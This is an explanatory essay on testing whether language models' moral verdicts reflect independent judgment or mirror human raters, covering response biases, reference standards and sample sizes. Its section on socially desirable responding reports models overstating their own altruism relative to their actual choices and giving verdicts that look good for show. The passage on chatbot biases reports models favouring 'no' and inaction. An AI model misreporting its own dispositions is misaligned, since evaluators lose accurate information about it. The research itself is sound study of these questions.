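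This evidence concerns the endorsement of general values, and the pattern may differ for forecasts of verdicts on particular cases. Accuracy may also not divide simply between Western and non-Western countries. In the family survey, Llama's forecasts were among the most accurate for India and South Africa and among the least accurate for France and Finland. GPT-4.1's forecasts were least accurate for Denmark, Taiwan, France, Greece and Japan.

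Newer models may predict too much condemnation. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) had people and six models read 450 short accounts of someone breaking a norm and predict how relatives, acquaintances and strangers would feel and respond. The models, which included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, predicted punishment in many cases where people expected observers to do nothing. The three open models greatly overestimated gossip, and GPT-5.2, Gemini and Claude predicted too much contempt from acquaintances and strangers. GPT-5.2 and Gemini rated the acts themselves about as wrong as people did, so their harsher predictions don't simply reflect harsher verdicts.

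"Too much" here means more than people expected. Rai and colleagues had no record of what observers actually do. Some versions of a scenario had as few as three raters, too few to estimate a share for a single case. The study also asked about reactions to an act rather than verdicts on it. If the tendency extended to verdicts, a model would forecast more condemnation than its raters express, and its own verdicts would look lenient compared with its forecasts.

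Models show a different bias when they predict choices between gambles. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, used 9,831 problems such as "would you rather have \$4 for certain or an even chance of \$10?" The gamble is worth \$5 on average, so someone who maximises expected value takes it, though plenty of people would prefer the certain \$4. People's actual choices correlated with the expected-value rule at 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting those choices, its predictions correlated with the rule at 0.94. Without that reasoning, the correlation was 0.28, so the reasoning seems to have led the model to predict more rational choices than people make. The models date from 2024, and people also tend to overestimate how rational others are.

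Nobody seems to have tested whether models idealise moral raters in this way. A model that does might forecast that the American panel, which condemned trapping stray cats, would also condemn trapping rats. If the model's own verdict is also that trapping rats is wrong, the gap between its verdict and its forecast will be close to zero, even though the model and the panel disagree about rats.

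## Other causes of a stable gap between verdict and forecast

Suppose a model's verdict differs from its forecast however researchers word the questions, and a poll confirms that the forecast is accurate. The model then does give a different verdict from its raters, but this doesn't show moral insight. The difference may come from a habit of answering "no", for instance, or from predicting the views of some other group.

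### A habit of saying no

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that chatbots lean towards "no" and towards leaving things as they are. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, all of which newer models have since replaced:

| Study | People | Material | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 285, representative of the US | 13 moral dilemmas, 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good | Models favoured inaction more than people did in the dilemmas, and were more altruistic in the conflicts |
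| 2 | 474 | Dilemmas in logically equivalent wordings | The preference for inaction recurred, and most models also leaned towards "no" |
| 3 | 491 | Everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit | Both biases recurred |
| 4 | – | Three versions of Llama 3.1 | Only the chatbot version showed strong biases |

In the reworded dilemmas, "yes" to one wording meant the same as "no" to the other. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports an average difference between "yes" and "no" of 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

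This bias can produce a gap because it affects only the verdict question. A model can answer "no" when asked whether killing rats with traps is wrong, but not when asked what percentage of people think so. Rewording the verdict question won't expose the bias if every version asks whether the act is *wrong*, so researchers also need to ask whether it is *acceptable*. A tracker that condemns the act will say that it is wrong and that it isn't acceptable. A model that just leans towards "no" will tend to answer "no" to both questions, which makes it look lenient when asked if the act is wrong and strict when asked if it is acceptable.

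Omission bias, the preference for harm that results from inaction over harm that results from action, is harder to isolate. People have it too, so an accurate forecast of their verdicts already includes it, and the gap reflects only how much stronger the model's bias is. It may not be a bias, since many philosophers think that causing harm is worse than allowing it. But the models also favoured inaction in choices about helping others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action, while the models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant doing nothing.

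Researchers can test for status quo bias by changing what counts as doing nothing. Suppose the previous tenant left rat traps in the kitchen. If a model's verdict against setting traps is based on the rats' suffering, the model should also favor removing these. If it rejects both setting and removing traps, it is favoring whatever is already there.

### Is it the word, the order or the verdict?

Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, accepts that the yes–no bias exists but disputes the obvious interpretation that models are inclined to reject things. When a prompt ends with "answer yes or no", a model that answers "no" could be favoring the word itself, the negative verdict it expresses, or the last option listed.

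To separate them, Huang took 20 dilemmas, 19 of them word for word from Cheung and colleagues. For each, Huang asked newer models either "Do you approve?" or "Do you oppose?", with either "yes" or "no" printed first. A respondent with consistent views says "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, so half its answers should be "no" in either order. Huang's figures imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 without extended reasoning answered "no" 66 per cent of the time when "no" came last and 48 per cent when it came first. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, they imply 93 and 60 per cent. GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models stayed close to 50 per cent. Reasoning reduced the effect in both Claude models.

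Next, Huang replaced the words with letters, so that "A" stood for "yes" in some prompts and for "no" in others. In the first version of the paper, from July 2026, the leading models showed almost no pull towards either verdict once a letter carried it. The pull towards the last option sometimes remained, and in Haiku it grew. (A small open model, Nemotron, did lean towards the "yes" verdict whichever letter stood for it.)

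In a later version with ten models, GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning off did show a substantial pull towards one verdict, 0.42 on a scale where 1 would mean always choosing it. When Huang replaced the whole question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", the pull shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, and chance could explain the remainder. Even an apparent bias towards a verdict may therefore depend on how researchers reverse the question.

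Huang tested different models from Cheung and colleagues, so their results don't show how much of the original bias came from answer order. The first version of Huang's paper reports that, with the original wording, the pull was smaller in Sonnet 4.6, and that the estimate was close to zero but imprecise once the order was balanced. Other evidence also suggests that the word itself contributes to the bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested for a tendency to agree but found a bias towards "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing neutral A/B options with yes and no raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 per cent, depending on the model. But letters can also affect answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and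 "(B)" changed models' moral judgments.

None of this explains the omission bias, which Huang's analysis doesn't address.

Huang also describes where the yes–no bias does most damage. Let $\theta$ be the model's moral stance, measured by ratings, from −1 (firmly against the act) to +1 (firmly for it). The probability that the model endorses the act in a yes-or-no question is roughly

$$P = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right),$$

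where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry model, $m$ is the pull of the format and $s$ describes how gradually the answer changes as the stance changes. For Sonnet 4.6 without extended reasoning, $m$ is about 0.13 for answer order, and $s = 0.16$ is within the range Huang estimated for Claude models. If the model is evenly torn ($\theta = 0$), the format alone moves $P$ from 31 to 69 per cent. If it is fairly sure ($\theta = 0.6$), $P$ moves only from 95 to 99.

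Suppose raters split evenly on the rats, the model forecasts this correctly, and its own stance is also neutral. When asked whether the act is wrong, with "no" printed last, the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.31, which is a gap of −0.19 from its forecast of 0.5. When asked whether the act is acceptable, it gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.31, which leaves 0.69 for "wrong" and a gap of +0.19. Either gap would recur whenever researchers repeated that question, but the two average to zero.

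Rating questions are safer than yes-or-no questions. When Huang changed the rating question's scale, wording and direction, the leading models' stances typically varied by only 0.12 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to +1. Repeating a yes-or-no question in the same words was a poor check, because most of the repeated answers were identical even where an equivalent question produced the opposite verdict.

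### A yes or no against a percentage

A gap can also appear because the two answers are on different scales. Consider a mirror that estimates what share of raters will call an act wrong. It reports this number as its forecast, and as its verdict it gives whichever answer it expects most raters to give. Both answers come from one estimate, yet they almost never match. The table shows this mirror's gap, and the gap of a softer one that follows the expected majority only most of the time (using Huang's formula with $m = 0$, $s = 0.16$ and a stance equal to the expected lead of "wrong"):

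| Estimated share who say "wrong" | Gap if the verdict always follows the majority | Gap if it usually does |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.30 | −0.22 |
| 45% | −0.45 | −0.10 |
| 55% | +0.45 | +0.10 |
| 70% | +0.30 | +0.22 |
| 95% | +0.05 | +0.05 |

Models are often this decisive. Huang notes that leading models gave one answer almost every time on dilemmas where the human sample in Cheung and colleagues' data split nearly evenly. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) likewise describes the two models tested as much more categorical than people.

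Ratings don't entirely solve this, because a mirror that reports the rating it predicts will be most common will show a gap whenever that rating differs from the mean of its forecast.

In all these examples the forecast alone determines the gap, so two acts with the same forecast must have the same gap. A tracker's gap can differ between such acts, because its verdict might be "wrong" for one and "acceptable" for the other even though it forecasts that 40 per cent of raters will condemn each. The most useful cases are therefore those where the model's verdict differs from the majority verdict it forecasts, since copying that majority can't produce them.

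### Giving the answer that looks good

People who fill in questionnaires often describe themselves as kinder and more diligent than they are, which psychologists call *socially desirable responding*. A model may have learned to do the same. It might say that killing rats is wrong because that sounds compassionate, while correctly forecasting that most anonymous respondents won't try to sound compassionate about rats.

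The evidence so far concerns models' descriptions of themselves more than their verdicts on acts. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) compared 24 models' self-reported altruism with how often they made the altruistic choice in a test. The self-reports averaged 77.5 per cent, while the models chose altruistically 65.6 per cent of the time on average. Eighteen models overstated their altruism by more than 5 percentage points. Grok 4 Fast's self-report was 89 per cent, but it made the altruistic choice 56 per cent of the time, not far above the 50 per cent expected from chance.

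*Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* tests something closer to moral verdicts. The two models used statistics about groups quite accurately in their own estimates, but condemned someone else for making the same kind of judgment. Self-presentation could explain this, since criticising a stereotype looks better than defending one. The paper also suggests that a model may infer that the person acted from prejudice rather than from the statistics, or may simply recognise a claim about gender as taboo.

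Having models choose between statements that are about equally flattering is a promising way to reduce the problem in personality tests. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine models personalities to play and asked them to fill in questionnaires in character. When the models rated statements one at a time, their answers shifted strongly towards what looks good. When they instead chose which of two paired statements fitted better, the shift was much smaller, and the answers still largely matched the personalities.

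Researchers could do something similar with moral verdicts by asking which of two acts is worse, where condemning either sounds equally kind. For example, they could ask a model whether it is worse to kill rats with traps or to keep hens in small cages, and then ask it to forecast which act the raters will call worse. If the model's apparent concern for rats was a way of looking good, the gap should shrink. But answers often look good because they are right, so matching them too closely on how good they look could remove some of the moral difference researchers want to measure.

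They can also check what the model does when nobody mentions ethics. If a model condemns traps but recommends them without hesitation when planning pest control for a warehouse, its verdict may be for show. This isn't conclusive either, since people often fail to live up to moral views they sincerely hold.

### Predicting a different evaluator

A stable gap can also arise when a model's verdict and its forecast are both predictions of human verdicts, but for different groups of people. Suppose a model has learned to predict what its developer's reviewers will approve, and those reviewers care more about animals than the public does. When asked for its own verdict on the rats, it says "wrong", as the reviewers would. When asked what 500 US adults think, it correctly forecasts that most will say "not wrong".

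Cheung and colleagues' last study suggests that developers do introduce biases of this kind. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed the omission and yes–no biases. The version trained only to predict text did not, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. In Dolan's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (2025), Maier attributes the biases to training the model on what "the company and its users considered good behavior for a chatbot". That is plausible, but the study compared versions of only one family of models, and chatbot training changes many things at once.

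Models from different companies also differ from people in different ways. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' ratings of short moral stories with average human ratings. On the whole, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. OpenAI's models were especially lenient about disloyalty. The study describes the overall pattern as a liberal slant, which the models could have picked up from liberal evaluators. But someone who thinks that harm matters more than loyalty could call it an improvement, so the pattern alone doesn't show whether the models merely reflect human judgments.

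Models' departures from human verdicts are harder to interpret as insight when they contradict each other. In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave seven models, all now old, 10,826 posts from the Reddit forum about bad behaviour. In one post, the writer refuses to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for an anxious 18-year-old sister. The forum's top comment blamed the writer. Two models agreed, two blamed the sister, two blamed nobody and one blamed both.

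Across all the posts, each model was fairly consistent with itself, but the models often disagreed with one another. Each would therefore show a stable gap if it forecast the forum's verdict correctly, yet they can't all be right. Taken together, the models came close to the forum's consensus. If they had all noticed something that the forum missed, combining their verdicts should have preserved it. (A single model's insight would get lost in the average, so this doesn't rule out that one of them had noticed something.)

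The evaluator can even be the person asking. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) cites work in which models adapted their moral justifications to the political identity mentioned in the prompt. Leaving such cues out of the verdict question removes the obvious cases, but a model may still assume a typical user.

Researchers can look for another evaluator by asking the same model to forecast how other groups would answer, such as professional ethicists or reviewers who apply the developer's published principles. If one of these forecasts consistently matches the verdict, even on cases where that group is probably wrong, the verdict is likely to be a prediction of that group's answer. Agreement on cases that the group judges well would be only weak evidence of this, because a tracker would agree there too.

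### Any verdict can be called a prediction

A sceptic can explain any unusual verdict as a prediction of some new evaluator's verdict, because for any list of verdicts we can imagine an evaluator who would approve exactly those. If the model disagrees with ordinary raters, perhaps it is predicting its developer's reviewers. If it disagrees with them too, perhaps it is predicting moral philosophers, or moral philosophers with more time to think. The same reasoning would imply that a pocket calculator only predicts what a faultless mathematician would write, and that early opponents of slavery were only predicting the approval of later generations.

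An explanation that fits every possible list of verdicts gives no information about a particular model. To make an informative claim, the sceptic has to name the evaluator before seeing the verdicts and explain how the model could have learned that evaluator's views. The claim that the model predicts reviewers who apply the developer's principles meets both conditions, and researchers can check it. A sceptic who says the model predicts a perfectly wise judge can't meet the second condition, because no such judge has left a record to learn from.

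The best reply to the sceptic is probably that even if a model is predicting an ideal judge, its verdict depends on the considerations that make the act right or wrong, as a tracker's does. Suppose the judge knows every relevant fact, understands everyone's point of view and makes no mistakes in reasoning. The model can't look up this judge's opinion of rat traps, so to predict it well, it has to consider what the judge would consider, such as how long the rat suffers, what diseases it might spread and whether sealing the kitchen would work instead.

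If the better verdict is defined as the one raters would reach after ideal reflection, then correctly predicting their verdict is the same as getting the answer right. A moral realist may object that these idealized raters would condemn an act because it is wrong, and that their condemnation doesn't make it wrong. Plato's *Euthyphro* raises the same issue about acts that the gods love. But if the idealized raters never make a mistake, the realist can also accept that a correct prediction of their verdict is a correct verdict. The two sides disagree about why the verdict is right, but this doesn't affect whether we should trust it.

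The reply works only if the prediction is accurate, and a model can mispredict what a wise judge would think. It learned whom people call wise from its training text. A model trained entirely on books from 1700 might represent the perfect judge as a gentleman who sees nothing wrong with slavery. A model trained today might represent the judge as someone who always finds merit on both sides, and so give balanced verdicts on acts that don't deserve them.

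Researchers can test for this by changing the facts and the judge's reputation separately. If they tell the model that a new trap kills instantly and painlessly, a verdict based on suffering should soften. If they tell it only that a famous ethicist approves of the old trap, without giving any new reason, the verdict of a model that predicts admired people's judgments will probably soften too. A tracker might also give the ethicist's opinion some weight, since experts sometimes know relevant facts or arguments, but it should give that opinion much less weight once the prompt has set out all of the ethicist's reasons and the model has found them weak.

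### The same verdict for different reasons

A model can reach the same verdict as human raters by different reasoning, so a match between its verdict and its forecast doesn't show that it merely reflects their judgment. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik et al., 2026) compared both verdicts and reasons on 500 short items, 100 from each of five areas of ethics. Three people judged each item, and seven models judged them all. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88 to 89 per cent of the items.

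The models matched people's reasons less well. In one item, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and is told, "No because I stole this car." All three people and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the people called it irrelevant, presumably because stealing a car has no bearing on how to pay a toll, but every model classified it as morally wrong. This was typical of the items about duties and excuses, where people most often chose "irrelevant" (38 per cent) and the three leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57 per cent). People also appealed to promises much more often than the models did.

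Some of the mismatch comes from people disagreeing among themselves. For everyday moral cases, Machidon and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that two judges both chose by the number that at least one of them chose. The average overlap was 0.35 between a person and a model, but only 0.42 between two people. The leading models overlapped with each other at 0.69. The five annotators shared a broadly Central European background, so people elsewhere might have given different reasons.

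Different reasons sometimes produce different verdicts. In another item, a seller claims to deserve good publicity from a customer who bought a nice truck. All three annotators found this reasonable, as a fair return for good service. The three leading models didn't, and Machidon and colleagues suggest that they required something more like a formal entitlement. If such a model correctly forecast the annotators' answer, the gap between its verdict and its forecast would come from a real moral consideration. That wouldn't settle whether a stricter idea of what people deserve is a better one.

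In the toll booth case the gap would be zero, although the model's stated reason differs from the one most annotators gave. Neither the zero gap nor the different reason settles whether the model is a mirror. Machidon and colleagues warn that stated reasons may not cause the verdict, and a model could predict that people will reject the excuse and then invent a reason.

A small change to the case could help. Suppose the reply is "No because I borrowed this car." People who thought the theft irrelevant will still reject the excuse, and they will be right, since borrowing a car doesn't change how to pay a toll either. A model that objected only to the theft may now accept the excuse. If it also correctly forecasts that people will reject it, its verdict and forecast will differ where they previously matched, which shows that the earlier match wasn't mirroring.

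## Testing whether the gap points toward better verdicts

A gap that passes all these checks shows that a model's view differs from its raters', but the model's view could still be worse. To judge which is better, researchers need a *reference*, an answer to each case that doesn't come from counting the raters' votes. Any sensible reference will agree with the majority on most cases, such as whether it is wrong to torture a neighbour. The informative cases are split items, where the reference and the majority differ.

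No published study seems to have combined a model's own moral verdicts, its forecasts of raters' verdicts and an independent reference, though several include some of these. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* has verdicts on reporting a crime, but its forecasts concern what people do. It also classes its question about what is right as one about an injunctive norm, meaning what society approves of, and a model that only mirrors human opinion would report the same thing. The etiquette study by Strimling and colleagues has forecasts of people's ratings but no separate verdicts. Kilov and colleagues compared models' moral reasoning with the public's but collected no forecasts. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), models allowed a preference in 32.6 per cent of their answers about personal choices and 15.3 per cent of those about norms, so they treat the two questions differently, but neither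 answer is a forecast of a poll. Dillion and colleagues' 144 scenarios come closest, lacking only an independent reference.

### The test in six steps

1. Fix the reference and the rival explanations. Before collecting any answers from the model, researchers publish the reference they will use, the groups that a mirror might be copying, and how often each explanation predicts that the model will side with the reference.
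2. Write new cases with two possible verdicts, on many unrelated topics, without looking at how models answer them.
3. Survey several hundred raters. Each gives a verdict and forecasts how the others will answer. Even with 500 people, a vote of 52 to 48 doesn't reliably show which side has the majority, so researchers should drop such cases.
4. Ask the model for its verdict and its forecast in separate conversations, with several wordings of each question.
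5. Drop the cases where the gap changes with the wording, or where the forecast misses the survey result by more than, say, 10 points.
6. On the remaining split items, count how often the model's verdict matches the reference. Then count how often the model rejects the majority's answer on matched cases, where the majority is about as large but the reference agrees with it.

Suppose 40 per cent of the raters say that killing rats with traps is wrong. The model forecasts 45 per cent and assigns a probability of 0.9 to "wrong" in every wording, so the case stays in the test. If the reference is "wrong", this is a split item, and the model's verdict matches the reference.

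Step 5 can ruin the test if researchers select large gaps instead of stable ones. Suppose the model correctly forecasts that 40 per cent of people will say "wrong". If its own verdict puts 0.95 on "wrong", the gap is 0.55, and if it puts 0.05, the gap is −0.35. Researchers who kept only gaps larger than 0.5 would discard every case like the second, where the model sides with the majority. In the remaining cases, the model would always side with the reference.

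The matched cases in step 6 guard against a model that disagrees with the majority regardless of the item. With two possible verdicts, the reference on a split item is the answer that the majority rejects, so a model that disagreed with every majority would get a perfect score. If a model rejects the majority's answer on 14 of 20 split items and on 3 of 20 matched cases, it disagrees selectively. If it does so on 14 of each, its score is not evidence of better verdicts.

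### What could serve as the reference

Each candidate depends on an assumption that researchers can't fully check:

| Reference | What they must assume |
|---|---|
| Known answers to factual questions | A procedure that works for facts also works for ethics |
| The panel's surprisingly popular answer | Moral answers attract more votes when they are right, and people can forecast the vote |
| Verdicts after information or deliberation | People change their minds for good reasons more than from social pressure |
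| Moral philosophers' verdicts | Training in ethics improves moral judgment |
| Verdicts that later became widely accepted | Moral opinion tends to improve |

Factual questions are the place to start because researchers can count the errors, although they can't directly test moral verdicts. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* describes an experiment with over 500,000 responses to 1,000 questions in 50 areas, which researchers could search for questions that most people get wrong. Prelec and colleagues' general knowledge statements would also work. If a model's stable gaps didn't point to the correct answer on these questions, there would be little reason to try the procedure on moral cases. Success would prove less, because developers train models on correct answers to factual questions and have no such answers for ethics.

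Finding the panel's surprisingly popular answer takes almost no extra work, since step 3 already collects the forecasts. But nobody has measured how often it differs from the majority's answer on moral cases. The nearest evidence is the 2009 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, in which the surprisingly popular rule would have kept the majority's answer on both the trolley problem and moral realism. The rule's proof may not cover moral questions, so it would be unwise to use this answer as the only reference.

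#### Deliberation

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, analysed a national experiment in which Americans discussed policy with people they disagreed with. The organisers brought 523 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend, while a control group of 844 only filled in the same questionnaires before and after (organisers' summary, *America in One Room*). The control group matters because opinions also drift without deliberation. According to Wikiwand's *America in One Room*, Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most, significantly on 19 of them, with no such shift in the control group.

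This shows that researchers can measure the effect of deliberation, but an item counts as split only if a majority flips, and parties can converge without that. If support falls from 90 to 70 per cent in one party and rises from 30 to 50 per cent in another of equal size, overall support stays at 60 per cent. The result also depends on when researchers ask. At a later event in the same series, Republican support for one proposal rose from 35 to 57 per cent over the weekend but was down to 48 per cent three months later, so the majority among Republicans flipped and then flipped back.

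There is some evidence that people respond to reasons in such discussions. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion after deliberation to the uptake of well-reasoned arguments, although the link varied with how a good argument was defined. For the rats, researchers could tell half the raters how glue traps and spring traps work and let them argue about the case for an afternoon, while the other half answer twice without either. The topics in Dallas were policies such as taxes and immigration, so it is unclear how often this would reverse a verdict on a moral case.

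#### Philosophers

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) surveyed 1,785 philosophers, who each answered between 50 and 100 questions. About 30 of the 100 were from ethics and related fields. The philosophers largely agree on some questions. *What philosophers believe* reports that 75.1 per cent of them think capital punishment is impermissible. American polls have mostly found majorities in favour of executing murderers, so this would be a split item for American raters. But 48.0 per cent of the philosophers accept eating both meat and other animal products, while 44.9 per cent favour vegetarianism or veganism. If philosophers are this divided over eating animals, they probably won't supply a clear reference for items about rats. Bourget and Chalmers also decline to claim that their results are a guide to the truth, because it isn't clear to them that philosophy converges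 on it.

Specialists can differ from the public for reasons other than expertise. *Bioethicists Today* (2024) surveyed 824 American bioethicists, who were more likely than the public to think abortion is permissible and less likely to approve of compensating organ donors. They were also much less diverse than the population. Some of the difference may therefore come from who becomes a bioethicist.

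Researchers can check whether irrelevant details affect philosophers less than other people. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) gave moral philosophers and laypeople five scenarios, each in two versions. In one scenario, a shark is swimming towards five swimmers, and Carl can divert it with loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman. Half the participants read that the noise would result in the swimmers "being saved", and half that it would result in the fisherman "being killed". Across all five scenarios, the wording influenced both groups, and the difference between them wasn't significant. The shark scenario was the most favorable to the philosophers, because only laypeople responded significantly to the wording, though Wiegmann conceded in the comments that this result wouldn't survive a correction for multiple tests. *Professional Philosophers’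 Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects* found that these effects were no smaller even among philosophers who reported expertise on the issues being tested.

#### Later opinion

Verdicts that became widely accepted later are an appealing benchmark, because later generations rejected the best-known moral mistakes, such as tolerating slavery. But most opinions change slowly. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) tracked 63 moral opinions in the General Social Survey, which polls Americans every two years. Its figures imply a typical change of 6.7 percentage points between 2010 and 2018, including sampling error. A change of that size would leave a view with 40 per cent support in the minority. Longer comparisons, such as the half-century one in *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*,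 allow more time for majority opinion to reverse.

A model could also side with future majorities just by recognising which arguments persuade people. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson had participants tick which arguments on a list support an opinion and which support its opposite. An opinion has an *argument advantage* if arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, which appeal to nearly everyone, support it more than they support its opposite. Using only these ticks and the general speed of past change, the researchers predicted how American opinion would move after 2018. They got the direction right on 68 per cent of 60 items, compared with 60 per cent for projecting past trends. Their accuracy rose to 76 per cent when they left out 14 items connected with the protests after George Floyd's murder and the attack on the Capitol.

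People on both sides of an issue tick much the same arguments, so a model could easily have learned these patterns from text. A tracker would also respond to harm and unfairness, so the finding fits either explanation. The pattern isn't confined to the United States. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the argument advantage predicted how norms changed on 33 issues across 94 societies.

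### Fourteen out of twenty

The following figures are invented to illustrate the reasoning. After all six steps, 20 split items remain, and the model's verdict matches the reference on 14. The researchers wrote down three explanations in advance. A tracker would agree with the reference 70 per cent of the time, because both it and the reference sometimes make mistakes. A mirror of ordinary raters would agree 40 per cent of the time. A perfect copy of the majority would score zero on split items, but a real mirror misjudges some votes and has response tendencies of its own. A mirror of more educated raters, whose views are closer to the reference, would agree 65 per cent of the time.

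The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result if the model is a tracker, divided by its probability if the model is a mirror. If a tracker sides with the reference at rate $t$ and a mirror at rate $m$, then for $k$ successes on $n$ independent items it is

$$\left(\frac{t}{m}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-t}{1-m}\right)^{n-k}.$$

For the two mirrors this gives

$$\left(\frac{0.70}{0.40}\right)^{14}\left(\frac{0.30}{0.60}\right)^{6} \approx 39, \qquad \left(\frac{0.70}{0.65}\right)^{14}\left(\frac{0.30}{0.35}\right)^{6} \approx 1.1.$$

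The result is 39 times as probable for a tracker as for a mirror of ordinary raters, but only 1.1 times as probable as for a mirror of educated raters. Someone who initially thought the three explanations equally likely should now give the tracker a 52 per cent chance, the mirror of educated raters 47 per cent and the mirror of ordinary raters 1 per cent.

Even the ratio of 39 is sensitive to a few results. Each success that turns into a failure divides it by 3.5, so at 11 successes out of 20 it would be slightly below 1. A tracker would score 11 or lower about one time in nine.

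The assumed rates matter just as much. Researchers can estimate a mirror's rate by polling the group it supposedly copies, but they can't measure the 70 per cent assumed for a tracker, because no model has been confirmed to be one. A sceptic may reasonably say that a tracker of a demanding morality would agree with the philosophers, or with a deliberating panel, only half the time.

### How many items it takes

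To reach a likelihood ratio of 39 against the mirror of educated raters, the model would have to keep up its 70 per cent over about 650 items. A researcher planning the study in advance might accept an 80 per cent chance of rejecting a given mirror at the usual 5 per cent level (one-sided). If the model really sides with the reference 70 per cent of the time, that takes roughly:

| Rate predicted for the mirror | Split items needed |
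|---|---|
| 40% | 16 |
| 50% | 37 |
| 60% | 142 |
| 65% | 548 |

Existing surveys are too small for the last row. The 2022 forecasts of American opinion covered 102 items, and many wouldn't be split.

The calculation also assumes that the items are independent, and moral questions come in families. When Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson sorted their 60 items by subject, they got only 21 themes. Several concerned free speech for different speakers, such as communists, atheists, racists and people calling for military rule. A model that supports free speech in general will answer these the same way, and researchers who count them separately count one opinion many times. If each topic has $m$ items whose results correlate at $\rho$, then $n$ items carry about as much information as

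$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Twenty items on five topics, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth eight, and the likelihood ratio against the first mirror drops from 39 to about 4. The 548 items in the table would become 1,370.

Researchers could use fewer items if they chose ones on which the explanations disagree more. The mirror of educated raters scores 65 per cent because educated raters agree with the reference on most of the items. Researchers could poll educated raters too and keep only the items where their majority also rejects the reference. That mirror's expected rate might then fall to 40 per cent, so 16 independent items could be enough. The tracker's rate may fall as well, because the remaining items are probably harder, or the reference is wrong about them.

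*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) has already compared eight models with both laypeople and legal professionals from elite law schools, using questions that earlier researchers had put to both groups. The models answered in the role of particular people, and most gave answers closer to the laypeople's. A model can resemble one group on questions about contracts and another on questions about rats, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison on their own cases.

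How researchers choose the cases matters as much as how many they collect. If they collect cases on which models are known to disagree with philosophers, a tracker will look like a failure, much as every model scored below 50% on Humanity's Last Exam. If they collect famous examples of moral progress, nearly every current model will do well. They can avoid both problems by drawing cases at random from a larger set that someone else wrote for another purpose.

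### When the model has read the answers

A model's verdicts can match a reference because the reference was in its training text. The philosophers' answers, including those on the footbridge dilemma and eating animals, are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, in a dataset called *PhilPapers Survey 2020*. Moral scenarios from psychology have the same problem. Schröder and colleagues describe an earlier study in which GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with people's at 0.95 on 464 scenarios, all of which psychologists had used before.

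A model cannot have memorised the answers to new cases, but it may still have learned the outlook of the people who will judge them. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) compared models with physicists and philosophers of science. The models' average agreement with various statements differed from the physicists' by 8.4 per cent, and from the philosophers' by about as much. If moral philosophers are just as easy to imitate, a mirror of philosophers would score close to 100 per cent on a test that uses philosophers as the reference, and would beat an honest tracker. A deliberation held after the model's training is safer, because the training data cannot include its results. Even then, the model may be able to predict which way discussion tends to move people.

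For verdicts that later became accepted, leakage is almost unavoidable, because every current model was trained on text about the abolition of slavery. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) found that instructing a modern model to answer as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove its knowledge of later events. The study instead used Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text from before 1930.

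*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several models of this kind, with training text that ends between 1875 and 1930. It measures how many bits each model needs to encode a byte of text, where fewer bits mean better prediction. The models needed 19 to 42 per cent more bits for text from after their cutoffs than for text from before. We would expect this if they hadn't seen later text, but Llama-3.1-8B, whose cutoff is 2023, also needed 42 per cent more, so part of the difference may come from the choice of texts. Researchers who want other cutoffs could train their own models on *ProgressGym* (2024), a collection of historical writing labelled by year.

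With such a model, the test could look like this. Many employers once dismissed women teachers when they married. Researchers ask Talkie whether that is wrong, and separately what share of its contemporaries would call it wrong. If it condemns the practice while forecasting that most people would accept it, it can't have copied the verdict from later writers. (It could have copied it from feminists of the time, so researchers would also need its forecast for them.)

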